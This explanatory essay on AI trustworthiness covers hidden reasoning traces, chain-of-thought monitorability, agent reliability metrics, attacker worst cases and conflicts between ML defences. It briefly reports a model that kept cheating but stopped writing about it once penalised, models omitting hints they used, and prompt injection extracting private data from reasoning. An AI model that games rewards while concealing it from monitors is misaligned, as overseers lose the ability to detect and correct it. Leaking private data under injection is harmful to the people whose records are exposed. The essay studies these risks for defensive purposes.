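Models learn more from worked solutions than from answers alone. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained small models on text from its large reasoning model, R1, and they became much better at mathematics and programming. A competitor could do the same with any reasoning it can read. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

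Privacy is another reason to hide the reasoning text. Suppose a patient whose file mentions a psychiatric diagnosis asks an assistant to book a dentist's appointment. The assistant properly leaves the diagnosis out of its message to the dentist, but its logged reasoning may well mention the diagnosis and add that the dentist doesn't need to know about it.

*Leaky Thoughts* (2025) tested reasoning models as personal assistants and found that this happens frequently. Longer reasoning made the final answers more cautious but put more private data into the reasoning itself. Prompt injection could then extract that data, and sometimes the models included it in the answer by accident. Hiding the reasoning from users doesn't protect the patient from the provider's staff or from anyone who steals the logs.

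Providers could train models to leave private details, such as a patient's diagnosis, out of their written reasoning, but this may make the reasoning less reliable for monitoring. When OpenAI penalised a cheating model for writing about cheating, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Training a model to omit a diagnosis differs from training it to omit its plans, but both reward reasoning for how it looks to a reader, so the model could learn to omit more than diagnoses.

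The reasoning that models write out is already incomplete. In Anthropic's 2025 planted-hint test, its Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only about a quarter of the time. In September 2026 OpenAI said that monitorability, meaning how well a reader of the reasoning can detect misbehaviour, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. If a monitor finds a plan to delete a table, that is a good reason to stop the agent, but finding nothing is a weaker reason to let it continue, and can become weaker still with a new model even if the monitor hasn't changed.

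### Should access depend on who is asking?

A common proposal is to give auditors full access and the public much less. This fits the evidence on copying, since a few auditors under contract are less likely to train a rival model than millions of anonymous users. It also gives the most material to the people who can test it. An auditor with the weights can switch off a mechanism and see how the model's behavior changes, and one with the raw reasoning can check whether the summaries leave out anything important. Users who see only a summary have to trust both the reasoning and the program that summarized it.

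Auditors don't all need full access. An auditor who studies a model's internal mechanisms needs the weights but can often work with invented inputs, while one who investigates a patient's complaint needs the reasoning in that patient's case, not the weights. Giving both of them everything would create two more places from which a thief could steal the model and the patients' records. The provider can also keep the weights on its own machines and let the auditor run tests there.

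A policy of giving the public less detailed explanations should distinguish between members of the public. An applicant who was refused a loan has a stronger claim to a detailed explanation than a curious stranger. If the bank checks an applicant's identity and explains only her own decision, she gets her reasons, and the stranger can't submit other people's records to infer whether they were in the training data (membership inference). Her letter should not include explanations that show other people's records.

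DARPA also wants explanations suited to distinct roles, but its aim is to make them relevant, not to keep information secret. An engineer may need to know which tool call went wrong, while a commander needs to know whether to trust the next recommendation. Both explanations should lead to the same predictions about what the system will do. If the engineer's explanation implies that the agent will delete the table again and the commander's implies that it won't, at least one is wrong, and someone with access to both has to be responsible for noticing.

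## What is reliability, and why is it not enough against an attacker?

An engineer can learn from an explanation why the agent deleted the customer table, but needs to know the agent's reliability to predict how often it will make such mistakes over the next thousand tickets.

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. A manufacturer can estimate this for a pump by running many pumps until they break. Every part of the definition is hard to specify for an AI agent. People may disagree about whether an agent failed if it reached the right result by an unsafe route. The conditions are hard to state because users can ask the agent for almost anything, and the websites and tools it works with keep changing.

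Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore measure several aspects of an agent's behaviour instead of one probability. They take four dimensions from industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | Question | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Results, actions and resource use across five runs |
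| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Success with reworded instructions, faulty tools or altered data formats, relative to normal success |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Confidence after each task, compared with the outcome |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Violations that a language model finds in the record of each run |

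"Safety" here covers only the damage an agent does while working on legitimate tasks, which is narrower than its meaning elsewhere. The study also leaves out attacks.

### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first was a set of 165 questions from GAIA, which typically require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The second was τ-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the remaining 26.

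Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, so the remaining randomness came mainly from small numerical differences between server runs. The researchers also reworded the instructions, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, and changed formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".

To test robustness to faults, they gave each tool call a 20% chance of triggering one, such as a timeout. The agent probably saw an error in only about 2% of its calls, because the testing software in their published pseudocode retries a faulty call up to three times. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time.

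Their measure of consistent results, for a task that an agent solves in a share p of its runs, is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task the agent solves 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one it solves half the time scores 0. Tasks it always solves and tasks it never solves both score 1, because the measure is meant to separate consistency from ability.

Suppose two agents each solve 60% of a company's tasks. One always solves the same 60 out of 100, so it scores 1 for consistency. The other has a 60% chance of solving each task, so it scores 0.04. The company can have its staff do the 40 tasks that the first agent always fails, but it can't tell in advance which of the second agent's results will be wrong.

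Even a high success rate falls quickly with repetition. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

Five runs give a rough estimate of p, and the formula then tends to overstate consistency. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and its score would average about 0.2.

### What two years of new models changed

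Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that succeeded at a task in one run often failed it in another. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

Faulty tools and altered formats did little damage, but that is weaker evidence of robustness if the agents saw few errors. Rewording the instructions still hurt several models, especially on GAIA, where a small misunderstanding can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search.

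Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more. But a weak model that always fails also counts as consistent. The models also ran at different temperatures. Reasoning models used their defaults because users can't change them, while the others ran at zero.

The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of real work, and that they tried only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) on each. The safety scores depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models it assessed. Running models at temperature zero may make them look more consistent than they are in normal use. The study gives good reasons to measure reliability separately from accuracy, but its scores are a poor guide to how often a particular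 company's agent will fail.

### Confidence that helps, and confidence that doesn't

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. The Brier score combines the two. If c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the study's version is

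Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent that reports 70% every time with one that reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. If both are right on seven tasks out of ten, their scores are:

| | Always reports 70% | Reports 95% or 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| Discrimination | No better than chance | Perfect |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

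The first agent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show staff which three results to check. The second is far more useful, even though it is less well calibrated.

Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination did not improve on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the latest models. On τ-bench it generally improved, but most models' confidence was still almost useless for telling correct results from incorrect ones. A company that lets an agent act alone whenever it reports over 90% confidence therefore has to test both calibration and discrimination on its own tasks.

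### Will more capable models become reliable anyway?

A model that solved every task would be perfectly consistent and could correctly report complete confidence every time. Some people conclude that reliability needs no separate work, because developers will get it by making models more capable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for a model with perfect accuracy, but reply that current models are far from perfect and that researchers keep writing harder tests.

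Newer results give the objection some support. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single runs and solved 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would almost never have solved a task all 20 times, so it must solve nearly half the tasks dependably. Kimi-K3 was nine points behind on single runs but solved only 17.6% of the tasks every time.

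Still, Opus 5 failed at least once on more than half the tasks, and a company that handles the same kind of refund thousands of times will run into those failures. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five repeats, but passed only 12 of them every time.

People also give better models harder work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 100 programming tasks written by engineers. On 80 of them, no model earned full marks in all five runs. Toptal, which recruited the engineers, selected the tasks for difficulty, so this result doesn't show how often the models fail at routine programming.

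Greater capability seems to make models steadier on work they have largely mastered. It has not yet made them dependable on work at the edge of their abilities, and none of these tests included an attacker.

### Why safety stays out of the average

The study's overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. For example, an agent could score 0.80 on the other three dimensions but cause a catastrophe 1% of the time. With a safety score of 0.99, it would average 0.8475 over all four dimensions, while the same agent without the catastrophes would average 0.85.

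Even the safety score can hide the difference between frequent minor violations and rare serious ones, because it is based on the violation rate multiplied by average severity. A serious violation has a weight of 1 and a minor one a weight of 0.25, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of its tasks gets the same 0.99 as one that commits a serious violation in 1%. Anyone deciding whether to use the agent needs to see frequency and severity separately, and the study reports both.

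The same reasoning applies to other measures. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps all of them separate and recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the tests begin, so good calibration can't make up for unauthorised payments.

### Chance and choice

Most users can live with a fault that strikes one request in a thousand. Someone who makes ten requests a week would meet it about once every two years. But an attacker who can make a thousand independent attempts has a

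1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of triggering it at least once, and a script can send a thousand requests in minutes.

Users want every run to succeed, while an attacker may need only one success. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the open model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of runs. It solved 10.9% of the tasks in all 20 runs and 89.4% in at least one. For a customer who wants refunds handled correctly every time, the relevant figure is 10.9%. If the task were to get the agent to reveal another customer's address, the relevant figure for an attacker would be 89.4%.

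An attacker can choose what to send as well as repeat a request. Let q(x) be the probability that input x makes the system fail. As with the two loss formulas in the first section, tests on ordinary traffic estimate the average of q(x), while security depends on its largest value.

Two systems can have the same average failure rate of 0.1% but very different worst cases. One might fail 0.1% of the time on every input. The other might always fail on one input in a thousand and never on the rest. A user notices no difference, but an attacker who finds one of the second system's bad inputs can make it fail every time.

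Calibration does not protect against this, because it is also an average. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on every ticket and is right on nine out of ten, but the tickets it gets wrong are exactly those with text pasted from another program. An attacker can send only tickets of that kind, and the agent will get every one wrong while still reporting 90% confidence.

Testers can learn something about the worst inputs without waiting for an attack. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate q(x) for each test query and extrapolate how its largest value grows with the number of queries. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. These forecasts help a developer who is about to go from a small trial to millions of users. They are less informative about an attacker who keeps refining a prompt, because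 refined prompts don't resemble a larger sample of the same traffic.

A reliability score can't provide a worst-case guarantee like the interval bounds for the toy loan model, however many ordinary tasks go into it.

### When every copy fails together

Redundancy is one of the oldest ways to make a system reliable. Suppose a company runs three copies of its agent and deletes a table only if at least two of them agree. If each copy misreads a legitimate ticket 1% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

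Now suppose a stranger writes a malicious ticket that fools each copy 90% of the time. The chance that it fools at least two is

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2%

so the vote has made the attack more likely to succeed. Majority voting amplifies whatever each copy does more often than not. Requiring all three to agree would reduce the attacker's chance to 73%, which is still high, and if the ticket fools every copy every time, adding more copies achieves nothing.

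Copies of a model rarely fail independently, even without an attacker. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of the same model each judged what a teammate was thinking. With Claude models, all three were wrong at once 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Redundancy may therefore become less useful as models improve.

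A second check helps most when it works differently from the first. A fixed database rule that blocks the deletion of whole tables doesn't use the ticket's text, so nothing the stranger writes can change what the rule blocks.

### Finding faults and recovering from them

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) reviews how engineers could adapt their established methods to AI. Before release, a team lists the ways each part of the system could fail, with the likely causes, warning signs and controls. It then runs accelerated tests, which expose the system to difficult conditions, such as corrupted memory or broken tools, more often than they would occur by chance. After release, the team records and fixes each failure, then checks whether the failure rate falls.

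A failure rate also requires a record of how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars tested in California from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo's cars dropped out of autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's only 58 times, but Zoox's rate per thousand miles was about seven times as high (0.593, compared with 0.083 for Waymo). Public collections of AI agent incidents usually lack data on usage, such as hours of work or the number of tool calls, so nobody can calculate failure rates from them.

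These methods can include tests with hostile inputs, which Pan and colleagues recommend. But a falling failure rate is weaker evidence of protection against attackers than against accidents, because an attacker, unlike ordinary wear, responds to a repair by trying another route.

Pan and colleagues add recoverability to the four dimensions. Recoverability is how well people can detect a failure, stop it, limit the damage and reverse it. They would measure how long detection and repair take, and how often a rollback to the earlier state succeeds. For the deleted customer table, this means noticing the loss quickly and restoring the table from a backup.

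Recoverability helps against attackers because restoring a table works the same way whether the agent misread an honest ticket or obeyed a malicious one. The company has to keep the backup where the agent can't reach it, or the same attack could destroy both copies. Restoring the table doesn't help the customers if the attacker copied it first, since nobody can make their records secret again.

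## Why can a defence against one risk increase another?

Some defences make a data leak more likely. For example, a bank that trains its loan model to resist doctored applications may also make it easier for an outsider to work out whose applications were used to train the model. Since a leak is permanent, a company needs to know about this risk before it adopts a defence.

### Adversarial training exposes training data

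In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) measured how training on deliberately altered inputs affects membership inference. They used three sets of training pictures: 1,900 photographs of 38 people's faces (Yale Face), 60,000 pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR10). For each set, they trained one classifier in the ordinary way and others with defences. Some defences were forms of adversarial training, and others trained the network to have provable bounds like those in the toy loan example.

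In the simplest attack, the attacker submits a picture and guesses that it was in the training data if the model's confidence in the correct label is above some threshold. A stronger version alters the picture first, to see whether the model stays confident. Half the pictures were training pictures, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the most successful attacks on each kind of model:

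| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training for provable bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 55.9% | 68.8% | 76.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 57.1% | 64.5% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 57.4% | 75.7% | Not tested on the full set |

Song and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the best result in each case. Real attackers would have to estimate the threshold from their own models, so they might do somewhat worse.

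The defence did make the models harder to fool. On CIFAR10, the ordinary model got none of the altered test photographs right, while the adversarially trained one got 47% right. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95% to 87%. Training against larger alterations made the privacy attack more accurate. The attack was right 66.5% of the time when training allowed each pixel value to change by up to 2 steps out of 255, and 75.7% of the time when it allowed up to 8.

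### What an attack accuracy of 76% means

On CIFAR10, adversarial training raised membership advantage from 0.15 to 0.51. Membership advantage is an attacker's true-positive rate minus their false-positive rate when guessing whose records were in the training data. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 people whose records were in the data and 1,000 whose records weren't, and flags 800 of the first group and 290 of the second as members. The advantage is 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51. The attacker is right about 800 members and 710 non-members, so their accuracy is 75.5%. With groups of equal size, the advantage is twice the amount by which accuracy exceeds 50%.

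An advantage of 0.51 doesn't make any single accusation reliable. If only 100 of 10,000 candidates were in the data, this attacker would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 2,871 others, so fewer than 3% of those he flagged would be members.

Averages can also understate the danger to particular people. In one test on the adversarially trained CIFAR10 model, a simple attack was right 90% of the time for one class of photograph and 64% for another. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) therefore proposes a risk score for each record. An attacker can use the same score to pick out only the records he can identify with high confidence.

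### Where the leak comes from

Adversarial training is meant to keep a model's answers steady around every input, but the developer can apply it only to the training records. The model has to learn the right label for a neighbourhood around each record, almost as if the developer had added many extra training points there. Each record therefore has more influence on the finished model, and the steadiness doesn't fully carry over to new inputs. The CIFAR10 model classified 96% of altered training photographs correctly, but only 47% of altered new ones.

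An attacker can exploit this gap by altering a photograph and guessing "member" whenever the adversarially trained model still labels it correctly. This flags 96% of members and 47% of non-members, which gives an advantage of 0.49, close to the 0.51 of the best attack in the table. The ordinary model correctly labels 100% of the training photographs and 95% of the new ones when they are unaltered, so guessing "member" whenever it is correct gives an advantage of only 0.05. Another attack on the adversarially trained model used its confidence on unaltered photographs and was 74.9% accurate.

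Song and colleagues also tested this explanation directly. They removed 60 training photographs, ten at a time, and retrained both models. The adversarially trained model's confidence in the removed photographs changed more than the ordinary model's.

Training for provable bounds did bring the attack close to chance on the clothing pictures, but those models fitted their training data badly, with accuracies of 75–90%, so they treated training pictures and new ones much alike. When Song and colleagues used only a fifth of CIFAR10, which a network could fit well, one of the provable methods raised attack accuracy from 71.5% to as much as 78.5%. The leak therefore seems to depend on how closely the model fits individual records while becoming robust, rather than on robustness itself.

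### Overfitting and memorisation

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of side effects like this one, propose that overfitting and memorisation are behind them. Overfitting is the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record:

memorisation = Pr[correct answer after training with the record] − Pr[correct answer after training without it]

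Suppose a hospital trains a model many times, sometimes with a particular patient's record and sometimes without it. If the model diagnoses a typical patient correctly in 97% of runs with her record and 96% without it, her memorisation score is the difference, 0.01. For a patient with a rare combination of symptoms, the figures might be 95% and 20%, which gives 0.75. The model can learn about the typical patient from thousands of others, but few other records help with the unusual one. Memorising the unusual patient's record can improve accuracy if similar patients turn up later, so it is hard to remove memorisation without losing some of that accuracy.

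A model can memorise without overfitting, so equal accuracy on old and new data doesn't show that it protects privacy.

Removing the most exposed people from the training data may shift the privacy risk to others. Duddu and colleagues describe work in which the retrained model memorised other records instead, and those became easier to identify than before. Retraining a model after a deletion request therefore protects the person who made the request but may expose someone else.

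The survey names eight factors that influence overfitting and memorisation:

- the size of the training set
- the length of its "tail" of rare classes
- the number of input attributes
- how far the model relies on stable features, which keep their meaning when conditions change
- the smoothness of the training objective
- how much the model's outputs differ between datasets, groups of people or models
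- the distance of training records from the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes
- the model's capacity, roughly its number of weights

To predict a side effect, one takes each factor that matters to both the defence and the risk. If effective use of the defence goes with more of the factor, and more of the factor makes the attack easier, the risk should rise. It should also rise if both relationships run the other way. Otherwise it should fall. For adversarial training and membership inference, the entries are:

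| Shared factor | With effective adversarial training | The attack is easier when it is | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set size | Higher | Lower | Falls |
| Length of the tail | Lower | Higher | Falls |
| Reliance on stable features | Higher | Lower | Falls |
| Difference in outputs between training records and others | Higher | Higher | Rises |
| Distance from the decision boundary | Higher | Lower | Falls |
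| Capacity | Higher | Higher | Rises |

Simply counting the factors gives the wrong answer, by four to two. Duddu and colleagues instead use expert judgement to decide which factor dominates. Membership inference mostly exploits the difference in outputs, so they conclude that the risk rises, which matches the experiments. But most of that prediction comes from already knowing how the attack works.

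The row for differential privacy and adversarial examples, which share three factors, is easier to interpret. Private training is associated with a less smooth objective and shorter distances to the decision boundary, both of which make a model easier to fool. The third factor, the length of the tail, would suggest the opposite effect, but attackers who craft adversarial examples mainly exploit the first two. Private training should therefore make a model less robust, and most experiments support this prediction. In some experiments, however, carefully chosen training settings produced private models that were also robust. Some private models only look robust, because private training spoils the gradients that many attacks use. Attacks that don't need gradients still work on them.

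### Two predictions put to the test

Duddu and colleagues then tested two combinations that nobody had studied, choosing ones they already had convenient code for. Both tests used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

The researchers first predicted that training a model to treat groups more equally would make it harder to reconstruct a person's attributes from the model's output. With ten attributes, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted, while the model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.0%. With 20 or 30 attributes, the fairness training had almost no effect on the attacker's error. The researchers had expected the effect to fade because more attributes are harder to reconstruct anyway.

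The second prediction was that explanations would reveal the make-up of the training data. Unlike the leak in the earlier section on explanations, this one tells the attacker about the whole dataset instead of one person. The attacker had to tell whether women made up 50% of the records or some other share, and did better than guessing for most shares, with larger models leaking more.

Duddu and colleagues also report that using more attributes protects the data. With one explanation method and a share of 10%, the attack's accuracy fell from 81% with 15 attributes to 50% with 35. But their largest model in the capacity test used all 42 attributes, and the same attack reached 70% on it. The attack's accuracy must therefore also depend on something other than the number of attributes.

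Two successes, chosen for convenience, provide modest support for a general method. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework shows correlations rather than causes and may be missing some. For several pairs, including differential privacy and poisoning, it has too few shared factors to make a confident prediction. It also can't predict from tail length whether a defence will harm a minority, because people in a minority may not belong to a rare class. I would use it to decide what to test first, but not to justify skipping a test.

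### Why private training can fail small groups

The usual method of private training changes the weights θ in small steps. For a batch of B records with gradients gᵢ, each step is

θ_new = θ − λ [ (1/B) Σ clip(gᵢ) + (σC/B) ξ ]

Here λ sets the step size, and clipping shortens any gradient longer than C to length C. The last term is random noise, where ξ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and σ sets how much noise is added.

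For example, a model with one weight might train on a batch of ten records. Nine come from a large group that the model already handles well, and each has a gradient of −0.5. The tenth comes from a small group that the model handles badly, and its gradient is 6. Without clipping, the sum is −4.5 + 6 = 1.5, so the weight moves down, which reduces the error on the tenth record. Clipping with C = 1 reduces the tenth gradient to 1, and the sum becomes −4.5 + 1 = −3.5. The weight now moves up, and the error on the tenth record grows. If σ is 1, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the tenth record's clipped gradient.

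Cresswell identifies this uneven clipping as the main reason private training widens gaps in accuracy between groups. Exempting the small group from clipping would break the privacy guarantee, which depends on limiting every record's influence. When a group has few records, each must count for more if the model is to learn from them, but this also makes them easy to identify. Conversely, training methods that improve accuracy for a minority tend to make the model memorise its records.

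Cresswell illustrates the practical danger with an invented bank, whose compliance team finds a credit card model fair. The privacy team then asks for better protection, and the developers retrain the model with differential privacy. Nobody repeats the fairness test, and the bank starts turning down financially secure women. A bank could avoid this by rerunning every test after every change to the model.

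### How widespread are the conflicts?

Cresswell looks at all ten pairs among five aims (fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and measuring uncertainty) and finds examples in every pair of how pursuing each aim can harm the other.

Some of the least familiar conflicts involve how a model expresses uncertainty. Instead of a single diagnosis, a model can return a set, such as "flu or bronchitis", built to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. A larger set means more doubt. Adversarial training makes these sets larger even for ordinary inputs, and an attacker who sees them can identify training records more often. The 90% guarantee may also hold on average but fail for one group of patients. A hospital can correct this by enlarging that group's sets, but people make better decisions with smaller sets, so that group's doctors may get less useful advice.

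Cresswell looked for conflicts and deliberately left out cases where two aims help each other. His review therefore shows that any of these pairs can conflict, but not how often they do or how much damage results.

### Which defences can work together?

A builder who wants two defences could train a model with both and test it, but that gets expensive when there are many possible pairs. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, offer a quick rule called Def\Con. It depends on whether each defence acts before, during or after training:

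1. If both act at the same stage, check what the second one changes. If it changes the whole model or all the training data, expect a conflict, because it will overwrite the first. If it changes only some records or outputs, or nothing, expect no conflict.
2. If they act at different stages, check whether the earlier one relies on a weakness in the model. If it doesn't, expect no conflict.
3. If it does, check whether the later defence removes that weakness. If so, expect a conflict.

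For example, a company can watermark a model by planting a harmless backdoor in the training data, which lets it recognise stolen copies later. If the company then fine-tunes the model on clean data to remove any backdoors an attacker has planted, the rule predicts that the two defences will conflict. In the test on clothing pictures, fine-tuning cut the watermark's recognition rate from almost 100% to 10%, about the same as for a model without a watermark.

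The rule was right on seven of eight pairs that other researchers had already tested. Duddu and colleagues then tested 30 new pairs on a dataset of clothing pictures and one of faces, and counted a pair as conflicting if either defence became noticeably weaker on either dataset. The rule was right on 27 of them. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on compatible and on conflicting pairs, was 90% on the known pairs and 81% on the new ones. Adjusting the defences' settings resolved one of the unexpected conflicts, which raised the balanced accuracy on the new pairs to 86%.

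The 81% combines the rule's results on compatible and conflicting pairs, which were very different. Among the new pairs, it correctly identified all 22 compatible ones but only five of the eight conflicting ones, so all three mistakes were conflicting pairs labelled compatible. One serious mistake was adversarial training followed by pruning, which removes weights that may hold a backdoor. The face classifier got 37% of adversarial examples right with adversarial training alone but none after pruning, and no change of settings resolved the conflict.

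Duddu and colleagues left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, and the rule predicts a conflict for all ten. One of these pairs is adversarial training with differential privacy. Other researchers have combined the two by redesigning the training procedure, with mixed results. The combined training is also slow, because private training handles each record's gradient separately and adversarial training adds altered copies of the records. The developer has to include these copies in the privacy accounting.

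Two compatible defences can still be a bad combination, because the rule only checks whether they weaken each other. Adversarial training and explanations passed both the rule and the test, but each can make training records easier to identify. Combining them may therefore increase the privacy risk while both defences still work. Membership inference needs its own test, even if neither defence is related to privacy.

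### When one measure serves two aims

Some defences help with a second risk. Private training limits the influence of unusual records, and poisoned records are often unusual, so several studies have found that it also resists poisoning. Other studies attribute this benefit to particular training settings. If a fairness method gives groups favourable decisions at equal rates, the decisions reveal less about a person's race or sex. Adding differentially private noise to an image's pixels can also certify a model's predictions against adversarial examples, much as randomized smoothing does.

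A defence can also increase another risk through a side effect that is otherwise useful. Adversarial training on images often produces gradients that people find easier to interpret, which is useful for explanations. But Duddu and colleagues report in their survey that these clearer gradients also help attackers reconstruct training images.

More training data is one of the better remedies because it reduces the overfitting behind several of these conflicts. The survey cites a proof that larger training sets reduce the membership leak from adversarial training. But the company has to collect records from more people, whose privacy then depends on how well the model protects it.

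### Do the same conflicts occur in language models?

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers built before 2025, many of them small and trained on images. Language models usually overfit less, but they can still repeat training text word for word, especially if the model is large and the text appears many times in the data. So a builder can't rely on a small gap between training and test performance to show that a model won't repeat its training text.

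Some conflicts in language models also have little to do with memorisation. A framework built on overfitting and memorisation wouldn't have predicted that longer reasoning would expose more private data, or that a model would hide its cheating when OpenAI penalised it for writing about cheating.

The classifier results suggest what to check when a company changes a language model. Suppose it fine-tunes an assistant with differential privacy on thousands of customer emails and a few dozen examples of refusing dangerous requests. If the refusals produce unusually large gradients, clipping will reduce their influence, as it did for the small group's record, and the assistant may refuse less reliably. Safety training on real users' jailbreak attempts could make those users' prompts easier to identify. Unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen records without full retraining, might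 expose other people's records, as deletion followed by retraining did in classifiers.

These are guesses based on the mechanism, and the effects may be negligible in large models. The company can check by running the same refusal tests and membership attacks before and after each change. After unlearning, the attacks should cover people whose data remains as well as those who asked for theirs to be removed.

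## Can training be reproducible and private at once?

To compare a retrained model with the old one, a company would like to repeat its training runs exactly, which requires the random seed. But private training relies on noise that outsiders can't predict, and anyone who has the seed can compute the noise.

A hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease. The true count is 412. One patient can change it by at most 1, so for ε = 0.5 the hospital adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/0.5 = 2. The probability density of the noise falls by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, with each step of 1 away from zero. The hospital draws 3.1 and publishes 415.1.

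Suppose a hospital counts its patients with a disease, adds random noise and publishes the result, 415.1. An attacker knows the status of every patient but one, and 411 of the others have the disease. The noise was therefore 3.1 if she has the disease and 4.1 if she doesn't. Noise of 3.1 is 1.65 times as likely, so if he started at 50%, he is now 62% sure that she has it. If the hospital also releases its random seed so that others can repeat the calculation, he can compute that the noise was 3.1, subtract it and be certain.

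With a trained model, there may be no single number to subtract, but an attacker with the seed can run the training twice on the records he knows, once with the missing patient's record and once without it, and see which run produces the published weights. This attack works better the more exactly he can repeat the training.

Even a secret seed is dangerous if the hospital uses it twice. Suppose a patient asks the hospital to delete her record, and the hospital repeats the calculation with the old seed. If the published figure falls from 415.1 to 414.1, anyone who knows whose record was removed learns that she had the disease.

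### Replicable algorithms

A different kind of repeatability gets by with a public seed. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, define an algorithm A as ρ-replicable if, for two fresh samples S and S′ from the same source and one shared seed r,

Pr[A(S; r) = A(S′; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ

Researchers first called this property "reproducibility" and later switched to "replicability", because "reproducibility" can also mean getting the same result when rerunning an analysis on the same data. The hospital's noisy count passes that easier test, since the same 412 patients and the same seed always give 415.1. But it is not replicable, because a fresh sample of patients with 398 cases would give 401.1 with the same seed.

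Rounding can make an estimate replicable. Suppose two research teams each sample 10,000 people to estimate how common a condition is, and the true share is about 41%. Their estimates will typically differ by about half a percentage point. If both teams divide the range into the same fixed intervals, such as 35–45% and 45–55%, and round each estimate to the midpoint of its interval, they will usually agree. But if the true share were 45%, they would disagree about half the time, however much data they collected.

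Impagliazzo and colleagues therefore shift all the intervals by a random amount, which both teams take from the shared seed. With intervals ten points wide, a boundary falls between the two estimates about 6% of the time, wherever the true share lies. Rounding adds an error of up to five points. To cut the 6% to 0.6% with the same intervals, each team needs 100 times as many people.

The seed can be public here because the random shift doesn't hide anything. Almost every sample leads to the same answer, so the answer and the seed together reveal very little about who was in the sample. But the teams do have to share the seed. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) cites learning tasks that no replicable algorithm can solve without a shared seed, and *Replicability and stability in learning* (2023) points out that a seed is difficult to share if nobody recorded it.

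Replicability still does not ensure differential privacy, because its guarantee covers typical samples rather than every possible dataset. If one team's estimate lies right next to a boundary, changing a single person's record can change the published answer, and everybody knows where the boundary is. Keeping the shift secret would reduce the chance of this to one in 1,000 for any given person, but that amounts to a δ of 0.001, which is far too large for a dataset of 10,000 people.

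### Converting one into the other

*Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) proved that for a broad class of statistical problems, if a private algorithm can solve a problem, a replicable one can too, and vice versa.

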